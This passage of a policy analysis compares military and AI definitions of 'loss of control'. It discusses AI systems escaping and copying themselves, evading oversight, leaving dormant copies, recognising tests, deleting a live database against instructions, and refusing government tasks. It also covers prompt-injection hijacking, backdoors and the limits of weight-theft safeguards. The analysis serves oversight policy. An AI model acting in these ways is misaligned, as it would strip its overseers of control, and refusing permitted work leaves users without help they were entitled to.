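| US and Chinese leaders, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political statement |
| US defence act for fiscal 2025 | Execution of the president's decision | Law that states a policy |
| General Assembly resolution, December 2025 | NC3 systems, including those with AI | Recommendation |
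| US report to the treaty conference, May 2026 | Informing and executing the president's decisions | Statement of policy |

Stronger promises would be hard to verify. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but inspectors could not tell what a computer was doing without seeing the code it was running, and a government could disguise the code. Lin concludes that states should rely on their own restraint. According to the SIPRI paper, governments could still agree on which uses of AI they find most destabilizing. Such an agreement seems worth trying even without verification, since a state has its own reasons to avoid a false alarm.

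"Human in the loop" is also vague about what the person has to do. The Arms Control Association takes its definition from the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons, under which a human must select and authorize specific targets. Someone "on the loop" can stop an automatic action but does not have to approve it. Neither description fits an officer deciding whether a radar signal is a missile. Lin imagines a fully automated process that starts with the sensors and ends with a confident recommendation to the president, who would be in the loop but would know only what the machine had reported.

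Few of these promises specify which human should be in control. The American texts name the president, and a British strategy of 2022 promises "human political control", but the Lima statement refers only to human control. The Soviet arsenal would have met the Lima standard during the three days when Gorbachev could not reach it, because Yazov and the General Staff controlled it.

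## How do definitions of loss of control for advanced AI differ from the military ones?

The main definitions of loss of control for advanced AI describe a system that people can no longer direct or stop. Unlike the military documents, they seldom involve a thief or an enemy taking the system. They differ on how long the loss must last and whether anyone has to be hurt, and several are as vague as the nuclear pledges about which people are supposed to be in control.

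### The definitions and their legal force

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The code lists possible sources of this risk, including misalignment with what people intend, deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to changes in the model's goals, in a passage quoted by Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. Under the code, developers must assess loss of control as one of four systemic risks, according to Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*.

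CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act, and developers can show compliance in other ways. The act's rules for general-purpose models are binding. They took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission was due to begin enforcing them a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

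The International AI Safety Report, a research review that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, has no legal force, and its wording on loss of control has changed. The 2025 edition described scenarios in which AI ends up "outside of anyone's control" and people have "no clear path" to regaining control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still describes AI outside anyone's control, but now requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible".

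The new wording resolves a doubt that Stix and colleagues had raised about the old one. Suppose engineers knew how to stop a runaway system, but only by shutting down every large data centre in several countries. The 2025 definition arguably wouldn't apply, because there would be a clear path to regaining control, but the 2026 definition would, because that path would be ruinously expensive.

California's Senate Bill 53 does not define loss of control. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Its full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, including "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". A state agency must review the law's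 definitions every year, but only those of the models and developers the law covers.

The longest definition is in U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. Any one of seven behaviours would count as loss of control: acting against instructions or programming, breaking rules set by designers or operators, changing safety constraints without authorization, operating beyond the intended scope, pursuing unintended goals, subverting oversight or shutdown, or behaving in any other unpredictable way that is harmful to humanity. The Department of Energy would test advanced systems for such incidents, and developers who refused to take part could not release their systems. The Senate sent the bill to a committee on 29 September 2025, and it does not appear to have advanced since.

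A 2025 report on preparing for AI emergencies from the research organization RAND, which has no legal force, defines loss of control more generally. It covers situations where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences (quoted in Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, 2026).

### Holder, cause, recovery and harm

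| Definition | Who has control afterwards | Cause | Can people regain it? | Harm required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military sense, for weapons | Often an enemy, thief or rebel unit; sometimes nobody | Theft, capture, mutiny, accident or a broken link | Often, and commanders plan for it | None |
| EU code | Not stated | Mainly the model's own behaviour | Not stated | None |
| Safety Report | Nobody | Not stated, but it treats the risk as a malfunction | 2025: no clear path; 2026: at extreme cost or not at all | None |
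| SB 53 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Death or bodily injury |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Not stated | The system's own behaviour | Not stated | None, except for the last of seven behaviours |
| RAND, 2025 | Not stated | Failure of human oversight | Not stated | Potentially catastrophic consequences |

SB 53 differs most from military practice in requiring harm. Under the Pentagon's 2016 nuclear manual, guards may have to regain control of a warhead because an intruder has got close enough to tamper with it. Under SB 53, a model could copy itself to servers abroad and run there for months, and the clause on loss of control would not apply until somebody was hurt. Another clause, on models that deceive their developers to get around controls or monitoring, might apply earlier because it requires a materially higher risk of catastrophe but no injury.

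The Safety Report's definition differs most from the military ones on recovery. Military planners expect to recover a stolen weapon, but the theft counts as a loss of control even if they get it back within the hour. If people regained control of an AI system quickly and easily, the incident would never have met the Safety Report's definition. This makes the definition hard to use as a warning, because people may not know how difficult recovery is until they have tried it. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026), which uses a similar definition, acknowledges that loss of control can be fully observed only after it has happened.

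The EU code's definition, by contrast, is too broad. Stix and colleagues point out that it arguably covers things that already happen, such as a model cheating on a test when its user wanted it to do the task. They also cite a coding system that wiped a company's live database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. Neither would meet the Safety Report's definition. An official who relied on the code's wording alone could receive many reports of minor failures.

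### What does "outside of anyone's control" leave out?

The Safety Report's definition requires a system to be "outside of anyone's control". On its face, this leaves out the central military case, in which a weapon still works but somebody else, such as an enemy or a thief, directs it. The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of priorities for AI safety research, uses the phrase "outside of human control", which has much the same effect.

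The layout of the Safety Report supports this reading. The report discusses loss of control under malfunctions, and cyberattacks under malicious use. It describes how an attacker can hide instructions in a website that "hijack" an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, and make it act against its user's intentions. But it treats this as a matter of reliability and cybersecurity.

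A human can cause a loss of control of an AI system in the Safety Report's sense, as long as nobody controls the system afterwards. An attacker might be able to start a system but not stop it, or might steal one that then ignored both the thief and its owner. Both cases would count, because the definition does not depend on how the system came to be outside anyone's control.

It is harder to tell whether the EU code counts the hijacking of a model as loss of control. If "humans" means the people responsible for the model, they have lost the ability to direct it, but if it means any people at all, they have not, because the hijackers can still do so. The list of causes favours the second reading, since it concerns what models do and how they develop. The list is not conclusive, though, because the code says only that the risk "may" come from those causes.

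Uuk and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by specifying whose control matters. They define loss of control as occurring when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. Taken literally, this definition would include a stolen copy that worked perfectly for the thief. But they limit their study to systems that seek power without anyone having intended it.

### Stolen models in California law

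Separately from loss of control, SB 53 classifies unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their modification or removal, as a critical safety incident if death or bodily injury results. Weights are the numbers learned in training that make up the model, and anyone with a copy can run it. This clause is the closest that the AI definitions come to the theft of a weapon, although a thief can copy the weights and leave the originals in place, as with personnel records.

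The Hawley-Blumenthal bill also lists loss of control separately from "a risk of weaponization by a foreign adversary", but the two can overlap. An adversary who hijacked a system could make it break its operators' rules, which is enough to meet the bill's definition of loss of control. The bill lists "scheming behavior" separately too, even though subverting oversight falls under both scheming and loss of control, so a separate listing doesn't necessarily mean that the drafters saw enemy use as distinct from loss of control.

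SB 53 is somewhat better evidence, because the rest of the law also separates theft of a model from a model escaping control. Large developers must describe how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorized transfer and, in a separate item, how they manage the risk of a model circumventing oversight. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", which does not describe theft, because a stolen model has not itself evaded control.

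*The Frontier Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a proposed federal law, treats theft and loss of control as separate kinds of incident, and its July text requires no injury for either. Stealing a developer's model weights would be a critical safety incident even if the thief never used them, just as the theft of a warhead is an incident whether or not it explodes. The meaning of "loss of control" would also matter more than it does in California, where the injury requirement excludes most minor cases.

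### Do military meanings transfer to AI?

Stix and colleagues think that definitions of loss of control from the military and other industries transfer poorly to advanced AI, partly because those industries have not considered an agent that itself causes the loss. Even when their definitions concern something that moves or spreads out of control, the cause is physical or biological. Examples from outside defence include a space station struck by debris and an infection spreading through the body.

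This difference affects which safeguards work. A warhead does not look for weaknesses in its lock or hide from searchers when it goes missing, and inspectors can assume it is the same whether or not they are watching. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models now regularly recognize when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

The argument applies less well to the people who operate the weapons. Armed forces have always had to control agents with purposes of their own, because soldiers can mutiny. The French generals in Algeria and the Soviet officials who isolated Gorbachev belonged to the command systems they disrupted. Screening and the two-person rule exist because trusted people may turn against their superiors. In their survey of defence usage, Stix and colleagues mention neither mutiny nor China's 2018 description of a weapon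 that nobody could stop.

Measures designed for disloyal soldiers may still work poorly on AI. Two AI agents built on the same model might go wrong in the same way at the same moment, which is unlikely for two officers with different backgrounds. Bengio and colleagues warn of such correlated failures. A second copy of a model may therefore be a much weaker check on the first than one officer would be on another.

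Security methods may also transfer even if the definitions do not. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) applies a technique for profiling hackers to AI systems. It considers an agent that escapes and gathers resources, and one that an institution deliberately installed but that goes beyond its intended role. The paper's example of the second is an Amazon coding agent that was given a routine bug to fix in December 2025 and deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. The paper concludes that outsiders could detect some such cases from public traces, although the comparison with hackers weakens when analysts have to work out an AI system's goals.

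Bollinger and colleagues knew of no confirmed loss of control on which to test their approach. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of relevant behaviour, such as deception and self-preservation, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". They meant that the evidence supports the concern but has serious limitations, not that the risk is small. Their evidence comes from models available up to mid-2025, which newer models have since surpassed.

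### Deviation, Bounded and Strict loss of control

Stix and colleagues responded to the disagreement over definitions by building a scale from scenarios. They searched 130 works for detailed explanations of how an AI system could bring about a particular outcome. They kept the 40 scenarios that also fit at least one of four definitions: the EU code's, the 2025 Safety Report's, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill's or the Singapore Consensus's.

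Only 12 of the 40 were concrete enough for Stix and colleagues to estimate their economic cost. They matched six to published estimates and made rough calculations for the other six. Four of the 12 end in human extinction. The other eight involve engineered pandemics, failures of critical infrastructure, a major war, a cybersecurity incident, economic disruption and the manipulation of people.

They then plotted the 12 by severity (how many people are affected and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). This produced a scale with three degrees. A Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

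The line between Deviation and Bounded loss of control is at $1.4 billion. It comes from a 2011 US government assessment that treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, which Stix and colleagues adjusted for inflation. Both axes run from 0, for a cost of $1, to 100, for a cost of $550 trillion, on a logarithmic scale:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion).

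The $1.4 billion line is therefore at a score of 100 × 9.15 ÷ 14.74, or about 62. The least costly of the 12 scenarios, at about $30 billion, scores about 71. None of the scenarios is a Deviation, so that category is based on the government's threshold and not on any scenario the researchers plotted.

A more serious weakness is that Stix and colleagues used the same economic estimate for severity and persistence. Every scenario therefore has the same score on both axes, so the graph cannot show whether severe losses tend to be persistent. The researchers explain that the scenarios rarely gave enough detail to estimate persistence separately, and they consider severity and persistence roughly equivalent in these 12 scenarios.

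Severity and persistence do not always go together. The hydrogen bomb that an American crew dropped off Savannah in 1958 is still missing, so its loss is highly persistent, but it is not known to have hurt anyone so far. Uuk and colleagues summarize the Bounded category as the opposite combination, a severe loss that people can quickly end, but no scenario could appear in that part of the graph.

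The three labels are still useful for telling a misbehaving chatbot from a catastrophe. Apollo Research presents them as approximate and suggests different legal obligations for each. But they measure how bad the consequences are, not who has control. A disaster that cost $30 billion would get the same label whether an AI system had acted alone or an enemy had directed it.

### Control loops, emergencies and goals

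Barrett and colleagues start from a systems engineering method already used in safety-critical industries. It treats a system as a loop in which a controller sends commands, actuators carry them out on some process, and sensors report the results. Control has failed when the system no longer stays within its safety limits, which can happen even if every component works as its designers intended.

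An analyst using this method looks for what could go wrong at each point in the loop. The Texas engineers who made a drone descend by sending it false GPS signals corrupted the information from its sensors, while a jammer interrupts the commands. An AI system can be either the controller or the process under control, so the method can describe military and AI failures in the same terms. But the method does not address how to give an AI system the right goals, and Barrett and colleagues leave open whether it would work for systems at least as capable as people.

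*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) starts from emergency response and adopts the Safety Report's 2026 definition, which covers cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Governments need a plan for regaining control in the first case, but in the second they can only do useful work beforehand, by preventing the situation from arising. Physical switches for cutting the power to data centres, for example, might make recovery costly rather than impossible.

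Gruetzemacher also separates accidental from adversarial losses, but unlike in military usage, the adversary is the AI system itself, which deliberately undermines human control. Accidental losses come from causes such as overdependence on AI or automated systems that interact too fast for people to intervene. Automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt trading on a stock exchange, suit accidental losses. An AI adversary could adapt to them, so Gruetzemacher recommends a planned series of increasingly drastic measures, ending with the shutdown of critical infrastructure. Unlike a stolen warhead, the AI could also have left dormant copies of itself, which responders would have to find before restoring service.

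Chin and colleagues object that most writers on loss of control never define control. Their own definition is the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people who want a dependable food supply can lose control of it because AI systems have disrupted it, even if no AI system has gained control of anything. Similarly, a drone's operator can lose control of it because of jamming, even if the jammer hasn't gained control of the drone.

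In this account, control also depends on whose goals are considered and at what level. When an enemy captures a drone, its owner has lost control and the enemy has gained it, and both descriptions are equally correct. The owner may also lose the drone but keep control of the wider battle. This definition covers both the military and the AI senses of the term, but it also covers a great deal else. Chin and colleagues accept that the potential for loss of control, as they define it, has existed for a long time. Their definition would be little help to an official who had to decide which AI incidents developers should report.

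## Should the capture of an AI system by an adversary count as loss of control?

Capturing an AI system takes control of it away from its owner, so there is a good case for calling capture a loss of control. But the label can mislead unless it also makes clear that someone else now has the system. The main definitions are inconsistent on whether capture counts, as six cases illustrate.

### Six cases under four definitions

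- Stolen weights: a spy copies a model's weights and runs the copy elsewhere, while the developer keeps the original.
- Hidden instructions: an outsider plants text in a web page or email, and an AI agent reads it and follows it.
- Backdoor: someone tampers with a model's training so that a secret phrase makes it serve them.
- Supplier's change: the company that built a model alters it against the wishes of the armed force that relies on it.
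- Disobedience: an agent ignores its operator's orders, but the operator can switch it off.
- Escape: a system copies itself to computers that its owner cannot reach and goes on running there.

The answers in the table come from an original analysis of the definitions' wording, not from rulings by a court or regulator. For the 2012 directive, they assume that the AI runs a weapon the directive covers and that "loss of control" means takeover, which is its probable meaning. For California's SB 53, they assume that someone has died or been injured, because the clause on loss of control applies only in that case. The table uses the Safety Report's 2026 definition.

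| Case | 2012 directive | EU code | Safety Report | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | Probably not: the owner still directs the weapon | Unclear: the owner cannot direct the copy, but the thief can | No: the thief controls the copy | Probably not: another clause covers theft |
| Hidden instructions | Yes: an outsider directs the weapon | Unclear: the user cannot reliably direct the agent, but the outsider may | No: the user can usually stop the agent easily | Unclear: the law does not define the term |
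| Backdoor | Yes, once someone uses it | Unclear: the owner's control is unreliable, but the attacker's may not be | No, as long as the attacker can direct the model | Unclear: the law does not define the term |
| Supplier's change | Only if the supplier had no authority to make it | Probably not: the supplier can still direct the model | No: the supplier controls the model | Probably not: the developer still controls the model |
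| Disobedience | No: nobody has taken the weapon | Yes: the operator cannot reliably direct the agent | No: regaining control is easy | Probably: the agent escaped its user's direction |
| Escape | No: nobody has taken the weapon | Yes: nobody can direct the system or shut it down | Yes, if regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | Yes: nobody controls the system |

None of the cases considered here clearly qualifies as loss of control under both the directive and the Safety Report. An officer who relied on the directive's 2012 wording would report the hijacked agent and might not report the escaped one, while an official who relied on the Safety Report would do the reverse. Most of the doubtful cases under the EU code arise because the code is unclear about which humans count.

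### What capture and disobedience have in common

The owner of an AI system loses much the same thing whether an adversary captures the system or it fails on its own. If an army's AI supply agent starts sending fuel to the wrong depot, the units at the front run short whether an enemy planted instructions in a delivery note or the agent misjudged its task. In both cases, the commander cannot rely on the agent to follow orders. This argument is weaker for stolen weights, because the developer can still direct the original model but can no longer decide who else uses it.

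Some of the safeguards are also the same. Stix and colleagues propose limiting where an organization uses an AI system, what the system can reach, and what it has permission to do. They recommend giving a system only the permissions its task requires. An agent that cannot order fuel shipments without a signature is less dangerous if it goes wrong and less useful to a hijacker.

Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have or could get enough access and ability to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. The two triggers they consider are a system with the wrong goals and a malfunction. A hijacking could be a third, since an intruder could use the same access that makes the other two dangerous.

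The most practical argument for including capture is that responders may not know the cause at first. If an agent begins copying files to an unfamiliar server, it could be following an outsider's instructions, a backdoor or a goal of its own. Responders would take similar first steps in all three cases: cutting the connection, stopping the agent and saving the logs. The Pentagon's nuclear responders likewise start by assuming the worst. A reporting rule that left out capture would let a developer delay reporting until it knew the cause, and would give it a reason to blame hackers.

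### Why the difference still matters

A captured system has a human controller, whom the owner's government can threaten, prosecute, pay or negotiate with. If a state found its stolen model running on a rival's servers, it could impose sanctions or offer a trade. These measures work because the rival has something to lose. Nobody knows what an escaped AI system would be unwilling to lose, or whether it would keep a bargain.

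Deterrence does not clearly separate human captors from AI systems. The Pentagon's 2014 strategy treated hostile groups that acquired weapons of mass destruction as difficult to deter. Gruetzemacher argues that robust preparations could deter an AI system, because a system that weighed its chances would be less sure of success. This might discourage a careful system but not one that overrated its chances. The distinction is therefore most useful when the captor is a state.

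The longer-term remedies differ more clearly. After an attack through hidden instructions, engineers can filter what the agent reads, tighten its permissions and return the same model to service. If the model itself was disobedient, restoring it from a backup also restores the fault. A backdoor combines features of both cases, because an outsider caused it but the owner has to retrain or replace the model.

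Gruetzemacher's own response plan shows why the cause matters. It prescribes different measures for accidents and for a hostile AI system, but does not cover how responders would detect an incident and verify which kind it was. Until responders know which kind it was, they can contain the system but cannot choose sensibly between those measures.

Counting hijackings and disobedience together would also make the statistics misleading. Suppose a regulator received 100 reports of loss of control one year, 90 of hijacking and 10 of disobedience, and 150 the next year, 145 of hijacking and 5 of disobedience. A legislator who saw only that the total had risen by half might well conclude that models were becoming harder to control, even though disobedience had halved.

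### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A supplier is harder to classify than a thief, because the customer chose to give it access. The US government raised this problem in its dispute with Anthropic. Defence and intelligence agencies have used the company's Claude models since 2024, and in autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of them. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, defence secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier from sensitive government systems.

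The government's argument was partly about takeover. In a memo of 2 March, the under secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or "alter the behavior of the model" during combat operations, which would leave the department operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

Anthropic replied that it had no means of doing this. After it delivers a finished model, it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" that model or see what the department asks it. A deployed model does not change on its own. To update it, the company must train a replacement, which the department and outside cloud providers test before anyone uses it in operations. The government did not rebut this evidence.

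On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had backed away from its argument about hidden access and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's remaining reason was its distrust of a company that had criticized it in public, and Lin ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation for speech. A week later Michael said that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

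The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reached the opposite result on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a case about a parallel designation under a different law. Two of the three judges held that the Pentagon had ample support for treating Claude as a security risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. A disagreement about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation had also left the department unsure that Claude would perform as needed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

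The law in the California case concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, while the law in the appeal concerns the risk that "any person" may sabotage or manipulate it. A supplier that is not an enemy could more easily fit the second description. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the appeals court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words indicate that it had different threats in mind. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the government's position, arguing that the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates when it "reserves control over lawful military uses" of its technology.

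On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026) and that companies could be punished for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in mid-November (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thinks the full court will probably take it, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Axios expected the government to appeal the California ruling (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

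If a supplier secretly altered a model during an operation, its customer would lose control much as it would to a hacker. The evidence before the California court indicated that Anthropic could not do this. The appeals ruling concerns a different risk, that a model may refuse a task because of how its maker trained it. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. A customer that could never make Claude do something has not lost that ability when Claude refuses, although an officer who discovers the refusal during a battle may see little difference.

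The government also had an argument about authority. Michael stated that the company's leaders told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of Anthropic's two limits. Such a call would have given a supplier a say in a military decision. But the limits were contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them, so the Pentagon could have gone ahead without an exception and faced a claim for breach of contract. Having to ask a supplier for permission is a sound reason to choose another one, but weak evidence that the Pentagon had lost control of Claude or was about to.

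### Warheads, weights and chips

Nuclear planners can try to recapture a stolen warhead because it is a single object, and getting it back deprives the thief of it. Model weights are a file that can be copied, so the police might seize a thief's computer and still not know whether another copy existed. Recovery can therefore never be as certain as it is for a warhead. An owner can recall or disable a stolen model only if every copy depends on something the owner controls.

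Protecting weights therefore depends mostly on preventing theft. In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND identified 38 ways to attack the security of model weights. They thought protection against the most capable states would require much more investment over several years. Developers can use some nuclear safeguards directly, such as screening staff, requiring two people to approve access to the weights, and keeping the number of copies small.

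Another defence makes use of the file's size. Suppose that a model has a trillion parameters and stores each in one byte, so the whole file is 8 trillion bits. Over a connection that carries a billion bits a second, a thief could copy it in

8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 8,000 seconds,

or a little over two hours. If the owner limited outgoing traffic to a million bits a second, the same theft would take about 93 days, which would give security staff far more time to notice. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced limits of this kind. They do not help if an insider walks out with a hard drive, and such a low limit would not suit servers that answer millions of users.

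Encryption is the nearest equivalent to a warhead's coded lock, but the lock is inside the warhead and stays there after a theft. Encrypted weights are useless without the key, but a computer has to decrypt them to run the model, and a thief who copies them while they are decrypted gets an unprotected file. A coded lock can also disable the warhead after too many wrong guesses, whereas a thief with an encrypted file can make another copy and keep trying, so the key has to be too long to guess.

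Some recent data-centre chips keep a model encrypted except in a protected part of the hardware, which makes it harder to steal. In 2025, however, academic researchers with physical access to server processors extracted secret keys from similar protections. An attacker who has the hardware, like one who has stolen a bomb, has time to try to defeat its protections.

The nuclear comparison fits the chips better than the weights. A large model needs many specialized processors, which are physical objects that an owner can count, trace and perhaps disable. Researchers have proposed chips that stop working unless someone renews a licence, and members of Congress introduced a bill in 2025 to require location checks on exported AI chips. These controls could limit both a thief and an escaped system if neither could find chips without them elsewhere, but a rival state with its own chip industry probably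 could. Gruetzemacher similarly favours cryptographic authorization built into the hardware of autonomous systems.

Locked chips would bring back the nuclear always/never dilemma. If an army's chips needed a licence from their manufacturer, they might stop working when an enemy cut the connection or when the manufacturer objected to the war. Pakistan had a similar fear about American locks for its warheads. A safeguard against capture can thus give a supplier the power that the Pentagon accused Anthropic of having.

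### Could an AI system be an "unauthorized party"?

If the "unauthorized parties" in the 2012 directive could include an AI system itself, the military and AI senses of loss of control would largely merge. A weapon that stopped following its crew's commands would then count as controlled by an unauthorized party, its own AI system.

The directive does not rule out treating a runaway weapon as an unauthorized party, because the Department of Defense left "unauthorized parties" undefined. But the wording makes this reading unlikely. The glossary defines an operator as "a person who operates a weapon system", so at least the authorized side is human. The phrase "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties" also implies that the system and the party are separate, whereas a runaway weapon would have to be both.

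The reading makes more sense when a second AI system is involved. For example, an agent managing a headquarters network could begin, without instructions, to send commands to armed drones, which accept them as genuine. The drone crews would then have lost control of their weapons to a system with no authority over them, much as they could to a disloyal officer. Designers can defend against this with the same authentication and access limits they use against hackers. Counting such an agent as an unauthorized party would require testers to consider the military's own AI systems as possible intruders. If an enemy had sent the agent, the reading would add nothing, because the enemy would already be the unauthorized party.

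If the weapon itself could count as a party, the directive would clearly cover a drone that flies off without firing, but testers would have to decide when a fault amounts to a party. A jammed rudder plainly does not, but a model that pursues the wrong target might, and there is no accepted test for distinguishing them. Anti-tamper devices, which keep outsiders away from a weapon's software, cannot protect the weapon from that software. A commander or manufacturer might also try to blame the machine, although under the principles that states adopted in Geneva in 2019, people remain responsible.

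### Naming who lost control, and to whom

A compromise would be to count both capture and disobedience as loss of control, but require anyone using the term to specify who lost control, to whom or what, and whether they can regain it. Chin and colleagues lend this some support by arguing that control is always relative to who has it and at what level.

Applied to the six cases, the middle course gives these descriptions:

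| Case | Who lost control, and of what | To whom or what | Can they regain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | The developer, of who can use the model | The thief | Seldom with certainty, because copies may remain |
| Hidden instructions | The user, of the agent's actions | The outsider | Usually, by stopping the agent |
| Backdoor | The owner, of what the model does after the secret phrase | Whoever knows the phrase | Yes, by replacing the model, once someone finds the backdoor |
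| Supplier's change | The military customer, of a model it relies on | The supplier | Yes, if the customer kept the earlier version |
| Disobedience | The operator, of the agent's actions | The agent, or nobody | Yes, by switching it off |
| Escape | Everyone, of the running copies | The system itself | At great cost or not at all |

The descriptions distinguish cases that the term alone confuses, but the test showed that the formula needs a fourth element to specify what someone lost control of. For stolen weights, "the developer lost control to a thief" wrongly suggests that the developer can no longer run the model.

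In the first hours of an incident, responders may be unable to fill in most of the description. A reporting rule could let them enter "unknown" and require a correction later, which would avoid delay and guesswork. The description would also make disagreements easier to see. In the Anthropic case, the Pentagon could write that it risked losing control of Claude to the company, and Anthropic could answer that it had no means of taking control. They would still disagree about whether a refusal built into a model before delivery takes any control from the customer.

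The middle course does not settle which incidents are serious enough to report. Even a chatbot that ignores a request for a short answer fits the description of disobedience. Legislators would have to add a threshold, such as injury, financial damage or a credible risk of either. They might reasonably set it lower for a stolen model than for a disobedient one, because the owner may never be sure of recovering every copy.
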